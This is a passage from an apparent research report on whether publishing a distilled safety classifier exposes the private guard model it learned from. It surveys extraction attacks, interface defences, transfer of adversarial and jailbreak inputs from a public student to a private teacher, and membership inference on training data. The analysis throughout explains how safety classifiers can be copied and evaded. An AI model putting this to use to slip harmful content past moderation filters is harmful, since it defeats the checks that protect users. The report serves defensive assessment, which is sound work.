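| Two-class logistic models (Tramèr and colleagues) | Scores | 41 on average | 100% |
| Two-class logistic models (Tramèr and colleagues) | Verdicts | 827 on average | Over 99% |
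| Neural networks with 20 hidden units (Tramèr and colleagues) | Scores | 54,100 on average | 100% |
| Neural networks with 20 hidden units (Tramèr and colleagues) | Verdicts | 108,200 on average | 99.2% |
| Two-layer network, 100,000 parameters (Jagielski and colleagues) | Unrounded raw outputs | About 1.2 million | 99.98% |
| Two-layer network, 400,000 parameters (Jagielski and colleagues) | Unrounded raw outputs | About 4.8 million | 99.3% |

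For the logistic models, the verdict-only method that needed the fewest queries trained a rough copy, queried the original on the inputs where the copy was least certain, and retrained. Searching for exact boundary points took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations from scores.

### Why deep networks do not yield so easily

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network is made of many small linear pieces, which meet where units switch on or off. Jagielski and colleagues located the inputs at which single units switched, compared the network's slope on either side of each input, and worked out the weights from the differences.

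Their method used about 12 queries per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of Musubi's PolicyLM, would take about 20 billion queries. And the method doesn't work on deeper networks, where an outsider who finds a switching point can't easily tell which layer it belongs to. The outsider also controls the inputs to later layers only indirectly, and small errors in recovering the first layer grow in later ones.

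Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks, even with only two layers, resist any query-based method. A network can be built to output zero except on a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and an outsider may need an exponential number of queries to find one of those inputs. Neither attackers nor auditors can therefore be sure from queries alone that a classifier has no rare exceptions.

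Researchers have made progress on recovering a classifier's weights from its verdicts alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, examined an attack that was supposed to require work only polynomial in the network's size. The attack requires inputs that make each unit switch, and they found that some units in trained networks almost never do. Finding such an input for one of these units becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, and ignoring the unit causes errors in everything recovered after it. They proposed inferring the missing weights from the next layer. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up a slow step of the original attack and reports that this makes extraction several orders of magnitude faster. Its experiments covered simple fully connected networks and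 LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

None of these methods is close to working on a modern text classifier. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles to using them on large language models: the inputs are words rather than adjustable numbers, the networks contain components that the methods can't handle, the interfaces round their outputs, and the models are orders of magnitude too big. Guard models built on language models present the same obstacles.

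### Copies that learn from answers

An outsider who can't recover a classifier's weights can still train a copy on its answers. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Krishna and colleagues copied text classifiers in 2020 by querying them with random or unrelated text. Those classifiers were built on BERT, a language model often used for classification, so they were more like a moderation classifier than the small networks in the table are.

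An outsider can copy a private classifier with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues used 250 queries to copy a classifier of photographed house numbers, and the copy agreed with the original on 96.4% of test images. The copy also learned a lot from the original's 73,257 training images, which the researchers had without labels. An outsider copying a comment filter can easily collect unlabelled comments to use in the same way.

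A copy can agree closely with the original even when the queries revealed little. In a larger experiment, the original was an image classifier with 193 million parameters that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. Jagielski and colleagues sent it all 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a public collection, and trained a copy on its answers. The copy's fidelity to the original was 96.2%, counting each model's five most likely labels. A model with the same design, trained on ImageNet's public labels without querying the original, had a fidelity of 95.1%. The queries had added 1.1 percentage points, and most of the agreement came from the copy and the original having learned the same task.

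Learned copies also tend not to match the original perfectly. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a classifier for images of clothing, changing only the random choices in training, and measured how often the resulting models agreed. They agreed on 93.4% of test images. Keeping all the random choices the same raised this only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors still introduced small variations. Agreement can be higher for other classifiers. In the same paper, a copy of the house-number classifier reached 97.6% with 4,000 queries.

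The remaining disagreements matter more than their number suggests, because an outsider looking for the original's mistakes will try odd inputs, for which a learned copy is a much less reliable guide. The clothing models agreed most reliably on typical images, but agreement fell to 67% on adversarial examples made from the original.

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to safety classifiers. It reports matching the rules of commercial guardrails at a rate above 0.92 for under $85. However, the researchers queried whole chat systems, so their result does not isolate a separate classifier.

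### Part of a production language model

Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover exact information about a large commercial model, although only about one layer. A language model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) it might produce next, so all the scores depend on only h numbers. If an outsider collects the full set of scores for more than h prompts, the later sets are combinations of the earlier ones. The outsider can find h by counting the independent sets, and can use the same data to recover the last layer's weights, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs.

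OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the results. The researchers found that h was 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and extracted the last layer of each for under $20 in total. They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo, which they agreed not to publish, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

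The attack relied on interfaces that showed users the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the probability of any token. An outsider could raise each token in turn until the interface showed its probability. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack, making it impossible or more expensive. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) suggests that OpenAI relied on the inefficiency of the remaining method, which works without seeing probabilities but needs far more queries. Removing users' control over token probabilities would have been more effective, but developers use it to block unwanted words and control the form of the output.

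A safety classifier should be much less exposed to this attack, which works only when a model returns more numbers than its last layer takes in. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns 13 scores. If the last layer of the model behind it took in 2,048 numbers, the scores could reveal at most 13 independent combinations of them, which is too few to work out that there were 2,048.

### Defences at the interface

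A provider can make extraction harder by returning less information, limiting or monitoring queries, or altering the scores it returns. All of these measures also affect honest users.

Rounding scores affects honest users the least. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did nothing to protect multiclass logistic models. Rounding to two or three places weakened their attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only verdicts. A newspaper with a threshold of 0.8 would hardly notice two-place rounding. An operator that needs very few false positives might notice it, because its threshold may have to be between 0.99 and 1, where rounding makes most scores the same.

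In the simplest cases Tramèr and colleagues tested, solving for a model's weights took 50 to 100 times as many queries when the model returned only verdicts. Withholding probabilities may do little against an outsider who trains a copy. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, copied an image classifier with 100 classes, and the copy was 47.3% accurate when it learned from full probabilities and 47.0% when it learned from the top label alone. With a ten-class original, the figures were 81.4% and 81.6%. The ten-class original usually gave its first choice a probability above 0.99999, so the other probabilities added almost no information. However, the copies were trained on unadjusted probabilities. An outsider who received enough decimal places could first spread the probabilities out, as Hinton and colleagues did in distillation, and might learn more from them.

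Honest users lose a lot if the classifier stops returning scores. The newspaper could no longer choose its own threshold or show its moderators the worst comments first, and researchers could no longer see when a classifier had almost flagged a harmless sentence.

Rate limits work badly because extraction can take fewer queries than ordinary moderation. A site that checks 20,000 comments a day sends more queries in one day than the 15,360 in the linear example. An outsider can also divide the work among many accounts. Anthropic reported that campaigns to copy Claude's abilities made more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 accounts, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Caliber*. That is an average of about 670 queries per account, few enough to pass for normal use. To enforce a limit across accounts, a provider has to pool its users' queries, which Carlini and colleagues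 describe as a serious privacy risk.

Query auditing means checking traffic for suspicious patterns. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in an attack may look plausible by itself, so evidence of the attack builds up only over a series of requests. But Wang and colleagues point out that heavy honest use can look like extraction. Providers therefore set their detectors cautiously to avoid blocking good customers, which lets some attacks through. Jagielski and colleagues add that detectors miss attackers who send an ordinary collection of inputs instead of adapting each query to the last answer. The problem is probably worse for safety classifiers, because their honest users routinely submit abusive content and may test many versions of a borderline sentence when writing a policy.

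Wang and colleagues propose giving suspicious accounts noisy scores instead of blocking them. Their system, Caliber, adds random noise to the classifier's raw outputs and lets the provider choose how much accuracy the account loses. If the noise is fresh each time, an outsider can send the same input repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging M answers divides the variance of the noise by M, so reducing the typical error to a fifth takes 25 queries. A provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same input. The outsider then has to find many near-identical inputs to average over.

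This guarantee covers only the recovery of the true scores for one input. A copy trained on thousands of inputs can average out some of the noise even if no input is repeated, and Wang and colleagues say that the minimum number of queries needed for extraction is still unknown. Honest customers whom the detector flags by mistake keep receiving plausible verdicts, but some of these are wrong at all but the mildest settings. A moderation service in this position would leave up threats and delete harmless posts without knowing why, which may be worse than being openly refused service.

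Antidistillation sampling alters the scores in a more targeted way. Its inventors designed it for language models, and Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it to classifiers. The provider keeps a small hidden student of its own and estimates, for each input and each class y, how much worse that student would become if it learned to consider y more likely. Call this estimate Δ(y). The provider then returns

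p̂(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(λΔ(y)),

where p(y) is the true probability and λ sets the strength. At a fixed strength, this hurt the provider more than the copier. With λ = 0.5 on the 100-class task, the copy lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy and the original lost 12.2, because the changes pushed some wrong classes into first place.

Ullah and Khojasteh therefore choose a separate λ for each input, just small enough to keep the original's top label unchanged. If that label leads the second-ranked label by 2 units on the log scale, and the alteration closes the gap by 4 units for every unit of λ, λ has to stay below 0.5. With this limit, the original's top-label accuracy did not change, while copies trained on the altered probabilities lost 17.4 points on the 100-class task, 29.6 on the ten-class task and 13.3 on a 200-class task.

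A copier can easily get around antidistillation sampling by ignoring the probabilities and learning from the top labels. Ullah and Khojasteh tested this and found that it worked exactly as well as it had without the defence. Antidistillation sampling therefore protects a provider no more than returning only labels would. It can still be useful if customers want some kind of score, but the scores they get are deliberately misleading.

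Altering the scores is a serious drawback for safety classifiers, because operators use them. The method preserves the top label, which for a classifier with two classes means keeping the score on the same side of 0.5. It could therefore change a score of 0.86 to 0.55, and a newspaper that blocks comments scoring above 0.8 would then publish the comment. Ullah and Khojasteh tested the method only on image classifiers with 10 to 200 classes, where it mostly alters the ranking of unlikely classes. A classifier that returns a single harm score has no such ranking to alter.

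### What published weights add

None of these defences applies to a student that people can download, because the laboratory can't see or limit their tests. Someone who tries 15,360 variations of a message on the private classifier leaves 15,360 entries in its logs, but they could try them on the student first and send the private classifier only the few that looked promising.

Someone with the weights can also compute exact gradients in a single pass back through the network. A gradient shows how the score would respond to a small change in each of the numbers that represent an input, and so which changes would lower it fastest. Through an interface that returns exact scores, an outsider has to estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time, which takes 769 queries for an input of 768 numbers. If the classifier is not linear, they must repeat the estimate after each step toward a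 lower score. Rounding or noise in the scores can also spoil the estimate.

However, these gradients come from the student, so they help against the teacher only if inputs that fool the student also tend to fool the teacher. The outsider can improve their chances by using both models. Jagielski and colleagues list a public distilled version of the original among what an attacker may already have. Someone who starts with one can use their queries to correct it where it differs from the teacher, instead of building a copy from scratch.

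The student's published weights can also reveal some of the information that the interface withholds. A laboratory might round the scores it gives customers, or return only verdicts, but still train the student on the teacher's exact probabilities because that produces a better model.

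## Do inputs that fool the student also fool the teacher?

A downloaded student helps an attacker fool the teacher only if the two models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often this happens between image classifiers, between chat models and, in a few cases, between safety classifiers.

### Counting transfers

Suppose a laboratory collects 1,000 messages that break its policy and that both models flag. A tester alters each one while keeping it harmful, and 400 of the altered messages get past the student. Of those 400, 60 also get past the teacher. The transfer rate is

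transfer rate = (altered inputs that fool both models) / (altered inputs that fool the student),

which here is 60/400, or 15%. Dividing by all 1,000 messages gives 6%, which is how often the whole procedure succeeds. A laboratory needs both figures. If a sturdier student let through only 20 altered messages and the teacher missed 10 of them, the transfer rate would rise to 50% while the overall success rate fell to 1%.

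The teacher has to flag the original messages, or the count of altered messages that fool it will include some that it would have missed anyway. Someone also has to check that the altered messages still break the policy, because a classifier is right to pass those that no longer do.

A transfer rate of 15% doesn't show that distillation caused the transfer, because two classifiers that learned the same task from similar data will share some weaknesses even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. The laboratory can measure distillation's contribution by training a control model with the same design and texts as the student, but with labels from people or a different teacher. If inputs that fool the control also fool the teacher 12% of the time, training on the teacher's outputs accounts for 3 of the 15 percentage points.

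The baseline A(B), which measures what attackers can already do, is still needed alongside the control. Attacks on the control might transfer to the teacher as well as attacks on the student do, even though nobody has published a model like the control. Distillation itself would then be harmless, but releasing either model would still help attackers.

### Two linear classifiers

The mechanism is simplest when both models are linear, like the classifier in the extraction example. The teacher computes a raw score w_T·x + β_T and flags x when this is above zero. The attacker knows only the student's weights, w_S. The fastest way to lower the student's score is to move x directly against w_S. A step of length e in that direction lowers the teacher's raw score by

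e · |w_T| · cos θ,

where |w_T| is the length of the teacher's weight vector and θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose |w_T| is 2 and the teacher gives a message a raw score of 1. An attacker who knew the teacher's weights would need a step of 1/2 = 0.5 to reach the boundary. An attacker who knew only the student's weights would need a step of 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625, a quarter longer, if the cosine between the two sets of weights were 0.8. If the cosine were 0.2, they would need a step of 2.5, five times as long as with the teacher's weights. Longer steps are worse for the attacker because they are easier to notice and more likely to spoil the message.

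A change to an input can also be large enough to fool the student but too small to fool the teacher. Suppose the student's weight vector has length 2 as well, and the student also gives the message a raw score of 1. A step just over 0.5 gets the message past the student. With a cosine of 0.8, that step lowers the teacher's score only to about 0.2, so the teacher still flags the message. A step of 0.7 would fool both. A tester who stops as soon as the student fails will therefore measure a lower transfer rate than one who keeps going, as an attacker has good reason to do.

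A student can have high fidelity even when the cosine between its weights and the teacher's is low. Suppose a message consists of two numbers, and the second is zero in every ordinary message. A teacher with weights 0.4 and 1.96 and a student with weights 2 and 0 (and no constants) will agree on every ordinary message, since only the first number affects either score. The cosine between their weights is 0.2. The student couldn't learn the teacher's larger weight because the second number never varied in the student's training data.

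### Curved boundaries and whole words

In a neural network, the gradient replaces the weight vector and changes from one input to the next, so the formula is an approximation that works for small steps. Over longer steps, the student's and teacher's gradients can turn in different directions, so the student may predict the teacher's behavior well near an ordinary input but poorly further away.

An attacker can't change text by a step of 0.625. They can only add, remove or replace words, and each edit moves the input by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier stopped recognising an insult about "imbeciles" after "observations" was changed to "terms". An attacker has a limited list of edits like this one that keep the meaning, and few will point exactly against the student's gradient,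 so the cosine is a rougher guide for text than for images. It matters more whether the edits that lower the student's score also lower the teacher's. The two models may also split words into different pieces, in which case one edit can be a small change for the student and a large one for the teacher.

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the formula for the linear case and used it to work out what predicts transfer. A target with large gradients is easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Attacks transfer better when the surrogate's gradients align more closely with the target's. They also transfer better from a surrogate that would change little if trained on a different sample of data, because its weak points are less likely to be accidents of the sample.

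They tested these predictions on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. The surrogates and targets learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and they never queried the targets while building the surrogates. Images altered to fool a surrogate still transferred to the targets, even when the surrogate had trained on a fifth of the data. As predicted, the better a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer attacks through that surrogate came to matching the success of attacks made with full knowledge of the target.

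Demontis and colleagues also trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of surrogate. The simpler ones generally transferred better, because they had smoother and more stable boundaries. So a laboratory can't assume that a weaker student is a less useful surrogate.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a detector of malicious Android apps, which is closer to text because its inputs can't change by fractional amounts. The detector represented each app as 5,000 features, each present or absent. The researchers could add up to 30 features but not remove any, so that the app would keep working. The main findings held. However, all of these classifiers were far smaller than a modern guard model, and none of the surrogates had been trained on its target's outputs.

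### How closely students match their teachers

Distillation trains a student to give the same outputs as its teacher, but Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that the two end up almost identical only on easy tasks. When they distilled a small digit classifier into a student of the same design, using hundreds of thousands of images, the two agreed on over 99% of test images. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student again had the same design as the teacher and could in principle have copied it perfectly.

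Changing the training images helped only a little. With a teacher made of five networks, the best of many methods for varying the images produced 86% agreement between student and teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained control students on the outputs of a different teacher. These control students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from learning the same task.

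Controls matter even more for safety classifiers, which often choose between only two answers. Two such classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if they never make the same mistake. If a laboratory reported 92% agreement between its student and teacher, an outsider would learn almost nothing about whether the student had copied the teacher's errors.

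The students in the harder experiments failed to match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. In one test, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on those images only from 79% to 83%. Training was settling on a different solution from the teacher's.

The student's starting weights could affect whether inputs that fool it also fool the teacher. Stanton and colleagues started some students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student still disagreed with the teacher on many images, but at 37.5% agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference to agreement on test images, which was about 77% either way.

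A laboratory could make a student by trimming or lightly retraining its private classifier, which may be cheaper than starting from scratch. These results suggest that such a student could be an almost exact copy. A student that started from unrelated weights would probably differ more, even if it shared the teacher's design and learned from the same outputs.

More recent studies also find that students don't fully match their teachers. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students with the same design as their teachers never fully agreed with them, although when data was scarce, students that agreed more tended to gain more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship between how well language-model students reasoned and how closely they agreed with their teachers. A student can therefore be useful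 to the public without closely copying its teacher.

### Students copy mistakes

An attacker cares most about whether the student agrees with the teacher's errors. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, measured this separately from agreement on the teacher's correct answers. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text, and compared distilled students with two kinds of control. One learned from the ordinary labels, with the examples in a different order from the teacher's. The other was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability.

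The effect of distillation varied widely. The table shows how often some of the models disagreed with the teacher. It compares the control, which learned from ordinary labels, with students trained mostly on the teacher's outputs.

| Task | Control | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet photographs, ordinary teacher | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs, teacher trained on varied images | 19.6% | 13.6% |
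| Next character in Shakespeare, student the same size as the teacher | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Next character in Shakespeare, smaller student | 25.2% | 21.4% |

The ordinary Tiny ImageNet teacher had learned its training images almost perfectly, so its outputs on them added little to the labels the control already had. The other teacher was right on only 84% of its training images, and its students had more of its particular behaviour to learn. Stanton and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a teacher on half of a set of images. A student distilled on the other half matched the teacher more closely than one distilled on the teacher's own training images, though it was less accurate. Running a private classifier on new public text may protect its training data, but it could also teach the student more about the classifier's mistakes.

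When distillation did make students more like their teachers, it mostly increased agreement on the teacher's mistakes. In the Shakespeare task with equal-sized models, agreement on wrong answers rose by as much as 10 percentage points over the best control, compared with just over 2 points on right answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the fact that distillation, unlike training on ordinary labels, pushes the student to give wrong answers some probability when the teacher does. The imbalance may also arise because the controls had already learned many of the right answers, so agreement on those had less room to grow.

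The researchers then planted an error by training a teacher on a version of Shakespeare in which "tha" replaced "the". When completing "th" on clean text, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Students trained mostly on its outputs wrote "tha" 436 times on average, while controls trained on ordinary labels wrote it 106 times. A safety classifier that had wrongly learned to allow a certain kind of threat could teach its student the same error in this way.

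These were errors on ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial examples would transfer. Jagielski and colleagues' copied clothing classifiers agreed with the originals far less often on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. A student could share its teacher's common mistakes and still be a poor predictor of its rare ones.

Making the student smaller has mixed effects. In the Shakespeare task, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that narrower networks copied fewer of the teacher's errors. But Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates produced attacks that transferred better. The second effect might partly offset the first, so a laboratory would have to test its own student.

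### Distilled students as surrogates

Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, directly tested adversarial examples made on distilled students. They used two large image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, to teach a smaller one to sort photographs into ten classes. Some versions of the student switched between the teachers every few passes through the data, and others learned from both at once. They then altered 10,000 test images to fool each model and tested them on GoogLeNet, a classifier that had not taught the students.

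The table gives the share of altered images that GoogLeNet misclassified. The one-step attacks follow the gradient at the original image, while the many-step attack recalculates it as the image changes.

| Model used to alter the images | One step, limited total change | One step, same change to every pixel value | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (teacher) | 69% | 78% | 93% |
| DenseNet-161 (teacher) | 67% | 76% | 91% |
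| Both teachers together | 69% | 77% | 96% |
| Student that switched between teachers | 78% | 86% | 95% |
| Student that learned from both at once | 73% | 83% | 93% |
| GoogLeNet itself | 80% | 88% | 100% |

In single-step attacks, the student that switched between teachers was almost as good a surrogate as GoogLeNet itself, and better than the larger models that had taught it. In many-step attacks, it was slightly worse than the two teachers together.

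Pradhan and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the models' decision boundaries around a photograph of a cat. For changes of up to 6 pixel units, on a scale of 0 to 255, the student's boundary nearly matched those of the combined teachers and GoogLeNet. For changes of up to 50 units, the student recognised the cat only in a small, nearly circular region, while the teachers recognised it across large, irregular regions. The student seemed to have learned the boundary near the photograph but not its wider shape.

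This is what one would expect from curved boundaries, but the evidence is thin. The plot shows only a flat slice around one image, and each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The student's disadvantage in the many-step attack was only one percentage point, and the student still did better than either teacher alone. If the pattern holds for text, it would limit what an attacker can learn from a student, because replacing a word may move the input out of the region where the two boundaries match.

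The experiment also can't show how much distillation contributed, because the researchers did not report results for a small model trained without a teacher. Demontis and colleagues' findings suggest that the student's simplicity alone might have made it a good surrogate. The target was a third model, so the experiment didn't directly test attacks from a student on its own teacher. The altered pixels typically changed by about a tenth of the full range, and changes that large fooled GoogLeNet most of the time, whichever model produced them.

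*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that distilling one language model on another's answers to harmless requests made attacks transfer better. Distillation also made the models' internal representations more similar, from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one pair. Distilling within a model family hardly changed similarity, but this is weak evidence against transfer because those models may already be very similar. The main result suggests that a laboratory can't prevent transfer just by removing dangerous material from the student's training data. It may not apply to classifiers, however, because the study used chatbots, whose full answers contain much more information than a classifier's verdicts.

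Attacks can also transfer to a classifier from a model that never learned from it. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts designed to defeat an open chat model got past four guard classifiers, two of them OpenAI's private moderation models, about 82% of the time on average. Some of these successes may have been ordinary misses, since a guard model will pass some harmful requests however the user words them. Even so, some private classifiers already seem easy to evade without a student, so releasing a student would help attackers less.

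### Where attacks did not transfer

Other researchers have found very little transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that read both images and text. They could always find an image that made a chosen model give harmful answers, but the same image almost never worked on another model. This held even when the two models shared an image encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers, or were built on the same language model.

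The exceptions involved very closely related models. In one test, the models had the same components and starting weights, and the target was trained on all of the first model's data plus some more. Images made to attack the first model raised the target's score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model. In another test, the target was the same model after further training. The attack became less effective as that training continued, and it had little effect after three passes through the data instead of one. The researchers found no transfer when the target had the same starting weights but was trained in two stages instead of one.

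A student could be closely related to its teacher in this sense, especially if the laboratory made the student by retraining the private classifier. Continuing to train the teacher after the release might then reduce transfer, though nobody seems to have tested this on a safety classifier.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred strongly to most targets when they were developed against eight highly similar models together. A laboratory that publishes its student in several sizes, or releases a new one every few months, may gradually give attackers such a group. Testing each student separately would then underestimate the risk.

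These results may not apply fully to safety classifiers. An attacker has to influence a long series of words to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, but only has to change one verdict to fool a classifier. The researchers contrast their findings with earlier work in which attacks did transfer between image classifiers and between language models. They don't claim that transferable image attacks are impossible.

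Some evidence suggests that attacks also transfer weakly between safety classifiers. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that images altered to make one guard model flag safe content succeeded in 75.6% to 85.9% of cases on that model, but in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases on other guard models with different image encoders. A student that shares its teacher's encoder might be much more similar to its teacher than these models were to each other. The test also concerned false positives, while an attacker trying to get forbidden material through needs false negatives.

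A shared starting model may matter for text classifiers too. Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained toxicity classifiers from two public language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of two datasets. In each classifier, they looked for the attention head (a small component that combines information from different words) that contributed most to successful attacks. It was the same head in both BERT classifiers, and a different head in both RoBERTa classifiers. Two classifiers built on the same language model may therefore share weak points even if they were trained on different examples. If a laboratory builds its student on the teacher's language model but its control on another, it could wrongly attribute weaknesses to distillation when they came from the shared language model.

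### The missing comparison

Neither laboratories nor outside researchers appear to have published a test of whether attacks transfer between a classifier that a laboratory released and a stronger one it kept private. Some existing studies come close. Pradhan and colleagues used distilled students but attacked a third model. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* compared guard models with different image encoders, rather than a student and its teacher. Schaeffer and colleagues used closely related models that were not classifiers.

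Transfer was rare between unrelated guard models, but it may be more common from a student to its teacher. A student learns from its teacher's mistakes and may share its components or starting weights, all of which could make transfer more likely. The high transfer rates for image classifiers are not a reliable estimate for guard models, because they involved large changes to pixels and because text offers fewer ways to make small changes.

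OpenAI could run the missing test by checking whether inputs that fool gpt-oss-safeguard also fool Safety Reasoner. The result would be useful even if neither model learned from the other, because attackers can use the public model as a surrogate for the private one. OpenAI could publish the transfer rate, along with the rate for a control, without revealing the inputs that fooled both models.

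## Does the student expose the data its teacher was trained on?

Even a student that shares none of its teacher's blind spots could reveal something about the examples the teacher was trained on. A laboratory may have promised to keep those examples private. It may also want to keep attackers from learning which of their methods it has already seen.

### What the data could reveal

Some of a private classifier's training examples may be messages that users sent to a chatbot. Suppose an employer or former partner already has a copy of one. If they could show that it was in the training data, they would know that its author had sent it to the chatbot and that the laboratory had probably thought it worth labelling.

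Other examples may come from red-teamers, who attack the laboratory's models on its behalf, or from experts who write realistic hazardous text to teach the classifier to recognise it. The main danger with this material is that someone recovers the text itself. A membership test doesn't help someone who wants hazardous instructions, because they would already need to have the instructions to run the test.

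Classifiers that detect child sexual abuse are trained on real images of victims, so OpenAI and NCMEC kept their data under access controls. An offender who could confirm that the data included a particular image would learn that investigators had it.

Knowing which attack prompts were not in the training data would also help an attacker, who would probably try a jailbreak the laboratory had not trained on rather than one it had. Synthetic examples, like those Anthropic generates from written rules, don't expose users, but they could still reveal what the laboratory was worried about.

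### The likelihood-ratio test

Membership inference works because a model usually responds to its training examples slightly differently from new ones, most often by giving the right answer more confidently. But a model will also be confident about an easy message it has never seen. The likelihood-ratio attack accounts for this by estimating the expected confidence for each example separately. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) adapted this attack to distillation.

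Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a classifier's training data included a certain threatening message. They collect similar data and train 100 classifiers of their own, 50 with the message and 50 without it. They then record the raw score that each one gives the message, before conversion to a probability. Say the scores average 2.0 for the classifiers that trained on the message and 1.0 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group, asks the target classifier for its score s, and computes

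Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s),

where p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at s. If s is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90, then

Λ = exp(−(2.2 − 2.0)² / 0.5) / exp(−(2.2 − 1.0)² / 0.5) = exp(2.8) ≈ 16.

A score of 2.2 is therefore about 16 times as likely if the target trained on the message as if it didn't. That may still not be convincing. If only one in 100 of the messages the attacker tests was in the training data, a score of 2.2 raises the probability that a message was in it from 1% to about 14%.

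False positives matter even more when attackers test many candidates. Suppose an attacker has a million messages, and 1,000 of them were in the training data. An attack that catches half of these members but wrongly flags 10% of the other messages produces 500 correct answers and 99,900 false ones, so the attacker can't act on the results. An attack that catches only 5% of members but wrongly flags just one in 100,000 of the other messages produces 50 correct answers and about 10 false ones, which is accurate enough to act on.

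On equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack is right 70% of the time and the second 52.5%, so average accuracy would wrongly rank the first above the second. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack catches) at a very low false-positive rate. Many also report the AUC, which is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member (0.5 for guessing).

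### Private teachers and public students

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether distillation hides the teacher's training data. In what they call the private-teacher setting, the teacher learns from sensitive data and the student learns only from the teacher's soft labels on other, non-sensitive data. A laboratory that distilled its classifier on public web text would be in this position.

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed 5,275 duplicates, then trained the teacher on 30,000 of the remaining images and the student on the other 14,725. In the simpler version of their attack, the attacker trains imitation teachers and uses them to judge the student's scores. In the stronger version, the attacker also distils a student from each imitation teacher and uses those students instead, which requires knowing the real student's training data.

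The researchers measured how often the attack was right about each image, first on teachers and then on students. The students leaked less on average, but many images were nearly as exposed through a student that was not trained on them as through the teacher. For 5% of the images, distillation reduced the attack's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. For the same share of records, the reduction was less than 5 points in a set of shopping records and less than 4 points in a set of hospital records. Images that were easy to detect in the teacher also tended to be easy to detect in the student, so distillation often did little for the examples that most needed protection.

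To see how information about the teacher's training data reached the student, Jagielski and colleagues wrote an attack that used only the teacher's answers about the student's images. One target was a photograph of a red parrot, labelled as a bird. From the teacher's answers about ten other images, the attack could tell whether the parrot was in the teacher's training data 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the ten images showed birds. The others showed things with similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot tended to rate these as more bird-like.

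The attack multiplies the likelihood ratios from the ten images, so weak evidence accumulates. If each answer is only 1.2 times as likely when the parrot is a member as when it isn't, the combined ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.

The parrot was one of the clearer cases. Across all the photographs, the attack identified about one in 1,000 of those the teacher was trained on, while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It also required training thousands of imitation models. Each took seconds to train, but an outsider could hardly afford to train thousands of large guard models. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a safety classifier, though the mechanism could plausibly carry over. For example, a private message with an unusual slang word might shift the teacher's scores on public comments that use the same word.

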